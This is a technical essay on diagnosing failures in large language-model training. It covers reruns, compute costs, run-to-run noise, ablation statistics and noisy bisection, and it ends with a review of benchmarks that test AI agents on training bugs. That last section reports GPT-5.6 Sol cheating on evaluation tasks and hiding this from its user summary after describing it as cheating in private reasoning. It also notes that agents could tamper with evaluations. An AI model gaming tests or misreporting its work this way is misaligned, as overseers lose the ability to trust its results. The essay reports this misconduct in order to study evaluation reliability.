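*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that hardware faults can cause short spikes in the loss, the gradient norm and the attention logits, so they can look like the instabilities discussed earlier. The paper's remedy is to watch for suspicious updates and recompute the latest step when one occurs, which worked well in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. This is a controlled rerun only one step long. If the program is deterministic and the step gives a different result the second time, that suggests a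 hardware fault or a bug that depends on timing. If the result is the same, an intermittent chip fault is unlikely, and engineers can turn to the data, the settings and the code.

### The cost at 50,000 GPUs

A hypothetical training run on 50,000 GPUs is planned to last 90 days but fails on day 40. It uses about three times as many GPUs as the 16,384 Meta used for Llama 3 405B, according to figures published in 2024. Each day takes 1.2 million GPU-hours, and the full 90 days would take 108 million.

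| Experiment | GPU-hours (millions) | Share of the run | Days on one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm for two days, with the original run as the control | 2.4 | 2% | 2 |
| Two arms for two days each | 4.8 | 4% | 4 |
| A control and five separate suspects, two days each | 14.4 | 13% | 12 |
| Two arms from day 30 to day 40 | 24 | 22% | 20 |
| One replay from the start to day 40 | 48 | 44% | 40 |
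| Two replays from the start to day 40 | 96 | 89% | 80 |

The compute a rerun needs depends mostly on how long the fault takes to become visible. If the fault entered the weights on day 30, runs forked from a day 38 checkpoint will fail with or without the change, which may wrongly rule out the real cause. Every run then has to start from a checkpoint saved before day 30. A fault in the starting weights, as in SmolLM3, requires rerunning from step 0.

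One of Open-1B's instabilities appeared after about 2,000 steps, at most 750 GPU-hours into the run at the usual step time. A slower drift in the gradients began at around step 25,000, or roughly 9,300 GPU-hours. Reproducing this second failure from the start took about twelve times as much compute as reproducing the first, even though the model and the machines were much the same.

With five equally likely suspects, a team that runs the control and then reverts one suspect at a time needs three reverts on average. Including the control, that takes eight days and 9.6 million GPU-hours. Running the control and all five reverts in parallel takes two days and always uses 14.4 million GPU-hours. This saves an average of six days for an extra 4.8 million GPU-hours, but it requires 300,000 GPUs at once.

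Splitting the original cluster between two arms does not help much. Each arm, on 25,000 GPUs, takes at least four days instead of two, so the pair finishes no sooner than if the arms ran one after the other on the full cluster. The arms also run on a different layout from the original job. With only one cluster, testing several suspected causes together in one run saves more time.

Longer tests on more GPUs also encounter more faulty chips. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption. If the rate is proportional to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 50,000 would have one about every three days. The four-day, two-arm test would then have about a 74% chance of at least one such interruption, not counting errors that nobody notices.

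Safeguards can protect training against such errors, but they slow it down. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that forward-pass errors in the query and key calculations do lasting damage, so their system recomputes those parts as a check. Together with two other safeguards, this kept training close to normal when they injected faults into models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer. The three safeguards slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. On the hypothetical run, that would add 1.8 to 7.3 million GPU-hours, about as much as one to three two-day arms.

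A successful test wastes less compute than the table shows. If the changed arm trains normally, the team can continue from it, so only the control uses extra compute. A two-day test uses 4.8 million GPU-hours, but 2.4 million of those would then be training that the team had to repeat anyway. This makes it tempting to leave out the control.

### Patching without a known cause

A team that leaves out the control is patching the run. It goes back to a checkpoint, changes something that might help and continues training. On the hypothetical run, skipping the control saves two days and 2.4 million GPU-hours.

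The patch might only hide the fault, and the team might then discover on day 90 that it has to repeat the last 50 days, which would take 60 million GPU-hours. A control arm uses 2.4 million GPU-hours, so it is worth running if it lowers the chance of that repeat by more than 4 percentage points. A reduction that large is quite possible if the loss has risen and stayed high, but unlikely if the loss spiked briefly and the spike left no trace.

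Some teams patch automatically. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Chinese Ling models, describes a system that skips the update when the loss spikes and returns the affected data to a later batch at random. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate. This resembles PaLM's treatment, but keeps the data. It fits the team's view that spikes come from particular interactions between the data and the optimizer state, but doesn't test that view.

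The K2-Horizon team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, but went further back 40 times while pre-training its largest model. Resuming from the latest checkpoint often worked, but at step 200,500 the run resumed more than forty times and kept getting stuck. If each attempt lasted only the 20 steps or so until the next spike, forty attempts used about 3,500 GPU-hours. Going back to step 200,000 used only about 2,200 and finally got the run past the problem. The team deliberately sets no limit on such retries, because repeated failures at the same place are a sign that an engineer should intervene.

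A restart can also remove one spike without preventing the next. LLM360, the project behind an earlier model called K2, removed a spike lasting about 34 checkpoints by restarting from the checkpoint before it, but another spike followed. It published the spiking checkpoints alongside the normal ones, so outside researchers can compare the two without repeating the run.

Rollbacks helped only temporarily, so DeepSeek adopted two patches. Its engineers had noticed that spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these values worse. The first patch, Anticipatory Routing, uses a slightly older copy of the weights to choose each token's experts, so an abrupt change in the model cannot immediately change the routing. The second limits two values that the feed-forward layers multiply together, which keeps the magnitude of their product below about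 100.

Anticipatory Routing slows training by about 20% while it is on. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest DeepSeek-V4 model took about 9 million GPU-hours to train, so using Anticipatory Routing throughout would have added about 1.8 million. Instead, the system rolls training back a short way after a spike, turns Anticipatory Routing on for a while and then returns to normal training. DeepSeek reports that this avoided further spikes with negligible overall slowdown. It also says it is still an open question why its two patches work, so it has an effective fix and a clue about the cause of the spikes, but has not confirmed the cause.

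### Marin's failed and successful patches

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model had frequent loss spikes from early in training, although the same recipe had worked with 8 billion parameters. Unusually large optimizer updates always came before the spikes. Marin first tightened the limit on gradients from 1.0 to 0.2, then limited the updates themselves and skipped the most extreme ones. These changes made the spikes milder but did not stop them, and by step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable. The large updates were a useful warning but probably not the original cause.

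Marin then tried several forks from step 80,000. In one, engineers rebuilt the optimizer state with statistics from the last good checkpoint. That fork was stable for a few thousand steps and then spiked again. In another, they replaced AdamW with Muon. This fork also failed after a while, though Marin says it had not tuned Muon properly. These results made the optimizer state a less likely cause and moved suspicion to the model itself.

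Finally, the engineers added query-key normalization, the fix that DeepMind had tested in small models. They kept the trained weights and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and there were no spikes for the next 80,000 steps. At the assumed GPU speed, the recovery took about 1,800 GPU-hours, while training again from the start would have taken about 480,000.

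It is less clear that the missing normalization was the root cause. Marin's 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without it. The new warm-up may also have helped, since it came at the same time as the normalization. Marin suggests that better settings might have made normalization unnecessary.

Marin later replayed the final 32,000 steps of training, again with two changes. Near the end of the first attempt, the training loss had shifted suddenly while the validation loss stayed level, which suggested a change in the data. Marin suspected its shuffle, which placed item (a · x + b) mod N at position x in a dataset of N items. If a is small compared with N, neighboring positions get nearby items, so similar documents end up together. The training data also contained test questions from a mathematics benchmark.

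The second attempt used a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and both problems disappeared. It took the equivalent of about 190,000 GPU-hours and produced the better model, so the team had little reason to test the changes separately. But some of the improvement is hard to attribute because the changes were made together. For instance, the score on a programming benchmark rose from 29 to 43, but the second attempt had also added new Python data. Marin could have tested the shuffle itself without any training by listing which documents fell into each batch.

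### The reversal test

To confirm a root cause, a team has to reintroduce the fault and see the failure return. It can do this by removing the patch later, once the run is healthy, or by rerunning from the original checkpoint without the patch. Removing the patch later works well for persistent faults such as a bad data loader. Loss spikes are better tested from the original checkpoint, because they can depend on the model's state, which changes as training continues. The batches from PaLM's loss spikes, for example, caused no spike when replayed from a different checkpoint, but they may still have been necessary for the original spikes.

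Even then, the failure may disappear simply because the change disturbed the run. A third arm with an irrelevant change, such as skipping a few ordinary batches, helps test for this. If that arm still spikes, the fix looks much more convincing. On the hypothetical run, three two-day arms take 7.2 million GPU-hours, or about 7% of the total, not counting any repeats that a noisy result may require.

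Open-1B is a good small-scale example. In an early version, the gradient norm of the first block rose above 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. The developers changed one thing at a time, including the attention kernel, the attention pattern, the order of addition, the data sampler and the learning rate. None of these changes helped, but replacing the 8-bit linear layers with 16-bit ones did, which pointed to the conversion to 8 bits as the cause.

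The five failed replacements show that disturbing the run was not enough to cure it. The developers also had a plausible explanation for the instability. The model learned the spacing between its 8-bit values during training, and this spacing could grow until rounding errors overwhelmed the weights. When the developers instead calculated the spacing from the weights at every step, the instability disappeared, even though the layers stayed at 8 bits. This second fix is more specific than the first and makes the diagnosis quite strong.

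Marin's failed patches strengthen its case in the same way, since the spikes had continued through several other changes. But removing the normalization later would not simply undo the change, because the model had by then adapted to it. A better test would return to step 80,000 and repeat the new warm-up without the normalization. Running 5,000 steps would take the equivalent of about 30,000 GPU-hours, around 6% of the compute Marin had used by that point. If the spikes came back, the warm-up would no longer be a plausible explanation for their disappearance.

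DeepSeek could run a reversal test with even less extra compute, because its system already switches Anticipatory Routing on and off. Each activation comes with a rollback, and DeepSeek says that rollbacks alone can calm a run for a time, so the two effects are hard to separate. After each spike, the system could roll back and then randomize whether Anticipatory Routing switches on, which would take no additional arms. If spikes returned sooner without it, this would confirm that Anticipatory Routing works but not explain why.

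## Separating a real effect from run-to-run noise

Two runs with the same settings will probably end with slightly different results. Whether the gap between 2.30 and 2.32 in the first example needs an explanation depends on how much such runs usually differ.

### Where the spread comes from

The starting weights and the order of the data come from a random number generator. The generator starts from a number called a seed, and changing the seed changes the run. Some recipes also add randomness during training, for instance by setting random parts of a layer's input to zero. Even with all seeds fixed, a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the result through rounding. The evaluation is noisy too, because a benchmark is a sample of questions. A model that could answer half of all such questions will usually score between 47% and 53% on 1,000 of them.

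For their 2020 paper *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times on the same type of GPU with every seed fixed. Accuracy still varied by 2.9 points, from 77.3% to 80.2%. Parallel data loading could change the order of the images, and the library timed several versions of each operation at the start and kept the fastest, which could differ between runs. The range of 16 runs is typically about 3.5 standard deviations, so the standard deviation here was probably around 0.8 points. When the seeds were not fixed, the accuracy of a much smaller network varied by 10.8 points, even excluding runs that had failed outright. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey, 84% were unaware or unsure that software alone could cause such differences.

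### How large it is in language models

The final loss of a language model varies much less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the two effects were independent and additive, changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. Changing either one apparently produces most of the variation by itself, so fixing the data order alone reduces the standard deviation by less than a tenth.

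Other measurements are of a similar size or smaller. *SPICE* (2026) cites standard deviations of up to 0.011 over four seeds for models with 134 million parameters. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight runs with the same nominal seed, and each repeat came within 0.0029 of its original. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds per setting and could rule out improvements above about 0.005 at 360 million parameters and 0.0025 at 3.1 billion, which suggests a spread of a few thousandths at most in its runs.

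Benchmark scores are noisier. For models with 1 billion parameters, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations between runs of up to 2 accuracy points on most tasks for some training datasets. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds, and benchmark accuracy varied substantially even with the data order fixed. More test questions would not help much. In the fine-tuning runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between runs was about twice as large as the benchmark's sampling error, so even an unlimited number of questions would reduce the total spread by less than a fifth.

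A team can measure the spread by training the same recipe several times with different seeds and computing the standard deviation, σ. A few runs give only a rough estimate. With three runs, the true σ can plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large. With 20 runs, the range is about 0.8 to 1.5 times the estimate. A σ measured at step 2,000 may also be wrong at step 50,000, because the differences between seeds change during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds grow more alike, then diverge sharply, and later slowly converge again. In small models, the predictions never converge again.

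If the run-to-run standard deviation σ is 0.0082, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0082, or 0.0116. A gap of 0.02 is 1.7 of these standard deviations, and two runs of the same recipe would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. If σ is 0.002, the same gap is seven standard deviations and almost certainly real. The team cannot tell how large σ is without repeating at least one of the recipes.

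### How many runs a comparison needs

When one run with a change is compared to one run without it, a change that does nothing looks like an improvement half the time. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested this on a small model by renaming a variable, and the new version came out ahead in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Experiments are commonly designed to have a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). Let δ be the effect sought and n the number of runs in each arm.

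1. The average of one arm has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).
2. With no real effect, the difference stays within 1.96 of these standard deviations 95% of the time. The team therefore counts only larger differences as real.
3. With a real effect, the measured difference passes this limit 80% of the time if δ is another 0.84 standard deviations above it.
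4. This requires δ = 2.80 · σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

n = 2 · 2.80² · σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Detecting an effect as large as the noise (δ = σ) therefore takes 16 runs per arm. Each run of Hugging Face's standard 1-billion-parameter ablation takes 288 GPU-hours, so the 32 runs across the two arms take about 9,200 GPU-hours. Detecting an effect twice as large (δ = 2σ) takes four runs per arm, or about 2,300 GPU-hours in total.

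The approximation overstates power for so few runs because it treats σ as known. If the team estimates σ from the same eight runs, it has to use a t-test, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.45 and lowers the power from 80% to about 66%. Six runs per arm bring the power back above 80%. For δ = σ, using the t-test adds only one run per arm.

A team that has already run its baseline many times needs fewer new runs, because only the new arm adds noise to the comparison. In that case 8σ²/δ² runs are enough, or eight when δ = σ and two when δ = 2σ.

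Many effects that teams want to detect are smaller than σ, the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of 1 accuracy point when σ is 2 points takes 64 runs per arm. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate software, reports a σ of about 30 percentage points for the success rate of some learned actions. At that σ, a true gain of 7.7 points would look like a loss in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons, and detecting it reliably would take about 240 runs per arm.

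None of this is practical for the largest runs. On the hypothetical 50,000-GPU cluster, 16 two-day runs per arm would take 77 million GPU-hours, or 71% of the whole planned run. Experiments at that scale can only detect effects many times larger than the noise, such as divergence in one arm but not the other.

### Bisection when tests can be wrong

If every test gives the right answer, bisection finds the one bad edit among eight in three runs. Now suppose that the final loss varies from run to run, that the bad edit raises it by δ, and that the team knows δ and the old code's average loss. The team applies half of the edits, trains once, and concludes that the bad edit is in that half if the loss is more than δ/2 above the old average.

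This verdict is wrong if noise moves the loss by more than δ/2 in the wrong direction. The probability p of this is 16% for δ = 2σ, where δ/2 is one standard deviation, and 31% for δ = σ, where it is half a standard deviation. Plain bisection finds the right edit only if all three verdicts are correct, which happens 60% of the time (0.84³) for δ = 2σ and 33% of the time (0.69³) for δ = σ.

The number of tests the search needs depends on how much information each verdict provides. Before a test, the edit that caused the failure is equally likely to be in either half, so the entropy is 1 bit. After the test, the verdict is right with probability 1 − p, and by the earlier formula the remaining entropy is 0.63 bits for p = 16% and 0.89 bits for p = 31%. The test therefore provides 0.37 or 0.11 bits. Identifying one edit among eight takes 3 bits, so the search needs about 3/0.37 ≈ 8 tests when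 p = 16% and about 3/0.11 ≈ 28 when p = 31% (using the unrounded value, 0.109).

| | Perfect test | δ = 2σ | δ = σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 0% | 16% | 31% |
| Plain bisection finds the guilty edit | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| Information per test (bits) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Lower bound on the number of tests | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| Runs needed if the team repeats and averages each test, for a 95% success rate | 3 | 15 | 54 |

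The bound is for near-certain success. For a 95% success rate, it falls to about 7 and 24 tests, still less than half of what simple repetition requires. Repetition is wasteful because it uses the same number of runs for clear and unclear cases, then permanently discards half of the edits.

It is better to keep a probability for every edit, so that a wrong first result adds some runs but does not rule out the edit that caused the failure. If the first test at δ = 2σ points to edits 1–4, each of them rises from 12.5% to 21%, while edits 5–8 drop to 4% each. The next run should include two edits from each group, which splits the probability evenly. The team should also record the actual loss, since a loss far above the limit is stronger evidence than one just above it. At δ = σ, this can reduce the bound by about a third.

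Good initial guesses also reduce the number of tests needed. *BISCEPTER* (2026), a bisection tool for large software systems, uses the history of earlier bugs to choose where to split. In the systems it was built for, the most recent 0.69% of changes had introduced half of the bugs, and the tool needed about 26% fewer steps than ordinary bisection. Its evaluation did not involve unreliable tests, but the same principle applies to them. If one of the eight edits starts with a probability of 50% and the other seven share the rest equally, the initial uncertainty is 2.4 bits instead of 3, and the bound at δ = σ falls from 28 tests to 22.

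### Getting less noise from the same compute

The number of runs needed grows with σ², so halving the noise σ cuts that number to a quarter. One way to reduce the noise is to pair the arms by giving both the same seeds and data order, so that random variation affects both alike and partly cancels in the difference. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the new method improved on it by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. If the arms had been independent, the gain should have varied more than the baseline, but it varied less. Three seeds are weak evidence, however, and on a grammar benchmark the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 across the same seeds. Pairing should work best in short reruns from a common checkpoint, before the two arms diverge.

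Another way is to measure the loss on the correct answers instead of counting how many the model gets right. A model whose probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 40% has improved, though its score may not change. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the two measures on 30 benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores among models trained on different data divided by the noise between the last checkpoints of a run. With loss per byte of the answer, the ratio rose from 10.0 to 31.5 across all the benchmarks, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on one programming benchmark. If the fault affects the loss as clearly as a change of dataset does, a threefold improvement in the ratio means that detecting it takes about a ninth as many runs.

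Measuring the loss more precisely does not help diagnose some faults. It would not have shown why GLM-5.3-Flash failed to end its replies, for example, because the loss left out the final token.

Averaging scores from several checkpoints near the end of a run reduces noise without extra training. One model's accuracy on a science benchmark varied by 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, so the final checkpoint's score is partly luck. The benefit of averaging is modest. When Heineman et al. used models with 60 million parameters to predict which datasets would be better at 1 billion, averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%.

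The same team suggests using the spread between late checkpoints of one run in place of the spread between runs. It trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and benchmarks that were noisy by one measure tended to be noisy by the other (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). The correlation helps in choosing a benchmark but does not give σ. Late checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all of their training, so they may well differ less than separate runs do.

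Sequential stopping saves runs by checking results as they come in and ending the experiment once the answer is clear. Suppose the baseline is well measured, δ = σ, and the team accepts a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a missed effect. A fixed plan takes 11 runs, whereas a sequential test takes about six on average. The stopping limits have to allow for repeated checks, because a team that applies the usual 5% limit after each of five equal batches has a false-alarm rate of about 14%. *PACE* (2026) uses a test whose error rate holds no matter when the experiment stops. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a simpler procedure, in which a research agent reverts its edits one at a time and tries a second seed only if the first gives an unclear result.

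### When the fault itself is random

Most of these methods assume that the fault shifts every run by a similar amount. A loss spike that occurs in one run out of five violates that assumption, and the average over all five describes neither the run that spiked nor the four that didn't.

Run-to-run differences can be extreme when a model is fine-tuned on bad labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. With one random seed the model showed no damage, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed completely.

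If training is deterministic, repeats with the same seed are identical, so ten healthy repeats provide no more evidence than one. Averaging checkpoints doesn't help either, because 20 checkpoints from one healthy run don't show how often other runs spike, and averaging may hide a brief spike. Per-token loss makes a spike easy to see when it happens but does not make spikes more frequent.

Excluding bad runs is worse still, because in a diagnosis it would remove the failure under investigation. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports one setting on two seeds because the third diverged, and the space-autonomy agent ignores any repeat whose loss is more than twice the original's. Such exclusions make sense when comparing healthy models.

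The team has to estimate how often the spike occurs. If it occurs in 20% of runs, a useless fix passes a single test 80% of the time. The team needs fourteen clean runs in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, since a useless fix has only about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of passing that many. Testing one run at a time and stopping at the first spike still works well, because a single spike shows that the fix is not a complete cure, and a useless fix takes about five runs on average to produce one. A partial fix is much harder to confirm, because showing that the rate has fallen from 20% to 10% takes about 200 runs with the fix and 200 without it.

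A 20% spike rate estimated from one spike in five runs is a guess, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* used 20 seeds for each setting for this reason. A 35-layer model diverged in 15% of its runs when 5% of the training tokens were random. Four runs of that model would have shown no divergence about half the time.

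Bisection has the same problem. If the old code never spikes, a spike with half of the edits applied clearly places the cause in that half. A clean run only shifts the odds from 50:50 to 56:44 in favor of the other half. On average a test gives about 0.11 bits, as little as when δ = σ, so the search again takes around 28 tests.

Engineers can test a fix with fewer runs if they first make the failure more frequent. If a spike occurs in 80% of runs, two clean runs after a change are fairly good evidence that the change worked. Adding more random tokens or more layers made failures more frequent in the noisy-data experiments, but engineers then have to check that they are still seeing the same failure.

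The other way to separate a real effect from noise is to find a signal that appears before the failure and in more of the runs. In the same experiments, the largest attention logit at step 1,000 of 20,000 separated stable from unstable settings. When the learning rate was too high, runs began to diverge once this logit passed about 4,000. When the data was noisy, they began to diverge once it passed about 1,800. Some runs above these thresholds trained normally, so the signal can reveal a risky setting even when a run happens not to diverge. Measuring it takes 5% of a full run. The experiments used artificial noise in models of up to 5.2 billion parameters without query-key normalization, so the thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other training recipes.

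### Trying many things

If a team ablates 20 components that have no effect and tests each at the 5% significance level, one will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the best result also exaggerates its effect. With one run per ablation, the best of 20 useless changes will beat a well-measured baseline by an average of 1.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise. Comparing all 20 with a single baseline run is riskier, because an unlucky baseline makes most of them look like improvements.

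*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that seemed to improve with more training data until it was rerun with new seeds. With the original seed, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, and the run on the largest set was the best of 16. With three new seeds, the average scores for the four training set sizes were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407, and the largest set did slightly worse than the smallest.

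Automated search makes such errors more common because it tries more things, and each false success may become the basis for the next experiment. The agents in *PACE* modify themselves and keep a change if their test score rises. Under this rule they adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were not real improvements. With any of several statistical tests in place of the rule, they adopted fewer than one change per run. This shows that the tests are good at rejecting false improvements, but it gives little evidence about whether they would accept a real one. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that the agents interpreted as improvements really beat the best earlier result, yet later experiments built on 91% of them.

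The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 ablations, each must then pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the requirement from 16σ²/δ² to about 30σ²/δ² runs per arm. At δ = 2σ, that is eight runs for each ablation and eight for a shared baseline, or 168 runs and 48,000 GPU-hours at the 1-billion-parameter scale.

Testing in two stages takes less compute. The team first runs each arm four times, 84 runs in all, and then retests whatever looks significant. If one component matters, usually about two will pass the first stage, the real one and a false alarm. Eight new runs for each and eight for the baseline bring the total to 108 runs, or 31,000 GPU-hours, with about the same chance of finding the real effect. The retest has to use new seeds and leave out the first four runs, because luck in those runs partly determined which components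 passed.

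## How often AI agents find the cause of a training bug

In principle, an agent can do all the work described so far, from reading the logs to choosing an experiment and judging whether the result is more than noise. Several groups have tested this by giving agents broken experiments in which the cause of the failure is already known. The best scores range from 9% to 95%, depending largely on how many bugs the agent must find at once. None of the tests comes close to the scale at which a wrong diagnosis becomes very expensive.

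### Bugs from OpenAI's own research

The most realistic test is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its 41 bugs come from the company's research experiments, and each took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 78.05%. This is below the company's "indicative threshold" for High capability in AI self-improvement, a risk level in its safety framework.

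Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. If each bug counts once, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 88%, so the score is only a rough estimate of how Astra would do on other bugs of this kind. Solving one more bug would have raised the score to 80.5%. If the threshold is in the 80s, Astra could easily have scored above it on a different sample of 41 bugs.

The evaluation also includes six alignment-auditing tasks, in which the model has to rediscover misbehavior, or a badly designed training environment, that researchers had found in real experiments. Nobody tells the model what to look for, so these tasks are more like finding a silent failure than explaining a known one, and a separate score for them would be useful. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether they are among the 41. No whole number of successes out of 47 gives 78.05%, so it probably either counts them among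 the 41 or scores them separately. If they are among the 41, Astra solved between 26 and 32 of the 35 ordinary bugs, or 74% to 91%.

OpenAI says that Astra "improves meaningfully" over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it published Sol's score only as a chart, without the number. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* gives Sol a 16.2-point lead over the older GPT-5.5, but on an index that combines debugging with other research tasks, such as speeding up GPU kernels. If the index is a plain average of five tests, gains of about 20 points on each of the other four would produce the same rise with no improvement in debugging.

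Even with both scores, it would be hard to tell how much better Astra is. Suppose Sol solved 26 of the bugs, six fewer than Astra. If Astra solved the same 26 and six more, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If Astra instead solved eight bugs that Sol missed, and missed two that Sol solved, the figure would be about 11%. Telling these cases apart requires results for each bug, which OpenAI has not given.

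More important for this topic, OpenAI does not say exactly what the agent receives, whether it can run experiments, or how its answers are graded. Two details hint that the task involves reading more than rerunning experiments. OpenAI gives the agent one H100 GPU for two other tests in the same suite, which involve training or improving small models, but mentions no such budget for debugging. It also interprets the debugging results as showing a better ability to search large codebases, inspect experiments and identify likely causes of failures.

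Two tests with the same 41 bugs could give quite different scores depending on how strictly they grade answers. For the SmolLM3 bug, an agent might have answered "tensor parallelism" or that both GPUs had started from the same random seed. Engineers could get a healthy model after the first answer by turning off tensor parallelism, but they would need the second to know which line to fix. A lenient grader would accept both.

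### The test OpenAI gave up

The debugging evaluation replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A, an older set of problems from OpenAI's own work. When OpenAI reviewed the older set, it found that some problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret.

A few impossible problems can distort a score considerably. If a quarter of a test is impossible, a perfect agent scores 75%, and an agent that scores 30% has solved 40% of the solvable problems. Low scores on the old test are therefore weak evidence that earlier models were bad at debugging, and the gap between those scores and Astra's 78% doesn't measure progress.

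Replacing the test was reasonable. Some of the old problems may have been unsolvable because the researchers had found the answer by rerunning a large job, which the agent could not do. OpenAI doesn't say whether any were. If so, and if the company kept such problems out of the new test, that test is fairer to the agent but contains fewer of the bugs that only an experiment can explain.

### Silent faults in small training jobs

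*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public counterpart called SilentTrain Bench. Each task contains training code that runs without an error but produces a worse result than it should. The agent has to write a patch, which a program in a separate container grades by whether it restores the lost performance.

The defects come from real software. Some are silent errors collected for TrainCheck, the tool that looks for broken invariants. Others come from the commit histories of widely used libraries, such as PyTorch and DeepSpeed, and of small research programs, such as nanoGPT. The small programs make it easier to be sure that a single defect caused the loss of performance.

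Agents have 4 CPUs, 16 GiB of memory and 24 hours for each task, so they can run experiments, but only on very small jobs. If one training run takes ten minutes, an agent could repeat it more than a hundred times. It would rarely have to choose between two experiments for lack of time or compute, which is the usual problem in a large run.

Unusually, an AI agent built SilentTrain Bench. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks from a detailed human specification, watched other agents attempt them, and revised them over ten rounds. A version could be used only if the model's own reference solution scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on the real grading program. This is a good safeguard against the flaw in OpenAI-Proof Q&A. After the fifth round, the researchers split the process into two branches and gave expert advice in only one. The advice produced a harder benchmark.

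A silent bug may leave no trace in the logs and still be obvious to anyone who reads the code. One draft of a benchmark built this way included two textbook mistakes. In one, the program never cleared the old gradients, so PyTorch kept adding new ones to them. In the other, the data loader dropped every incomplete batch, which can leave nothing to train on if the dataset is smaller than one batch. Muse Spark scored a perfect 1.0, and the smaller Muse Glimmer scored between 0.875 and 1.0. A language model used to judge the benchmark's quality flagged both mistakes as well documented online and probably memorized by the models.

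Scores on the finished benchmark also need some care, because the process treats a lower score as a sign of a harder and therefore better benchmark, and keeps the accepted version on which Muse Spark did worst. If there were ten equally hard versions, each with ten pass-or-fail tasks, and Muse Spark could solve 60% of such tasks, its lowest score would be about 36% on average, purely by luck. Li and colleagues partly guard against this by also testing models that had no influence on the selection, and the scores of those models are better ones to quote.

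### From one bug to fifty

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) control the difficulty by planting the bugs themselves. An agent explores a working machine-learning repository and damages it in places it chooses, such as the data loading, model architecture or evaluation code. The researchers then use ablation to find which changes lower performance. This is easy for them because they have the clean repository, which someone diagnosing a real failure lacks.

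Another agent receives the damaged code without a list of bugs or a clean copy. It has an unrestricted shell, so it can read and edit any file, run any command and decide whether an experiment is worth part of its remaining budget. Of the tests discussed here, this one most clearly lets the agent experiment freely.

For grading, the repaired program is run in a fresh container to check whether its performance has recovered, and a reviewer that knows the planted bugs checks the code. The reviewer is needed because an agent could restore performance without finding the bug, by replacing the whole model with a better one or tampering with the evaluation. According to OpenAI, the evaluation organization METR detected so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks that it did not consider the resulting measurement robust. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, on machine-learning tasks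 with impossibly high targets, Sol often described its strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then downplayed or omitted this in its summary for the user.

The benchmark built this way has 88 tasks, made from four versions of each of 22 repositories, with nominally 1, 5, 10 or 50 bugs. Across 14 models, the best solve rate was 95% in the easiest tier (21 of 22 tasks) and 9% in the hardest (2 of 22).

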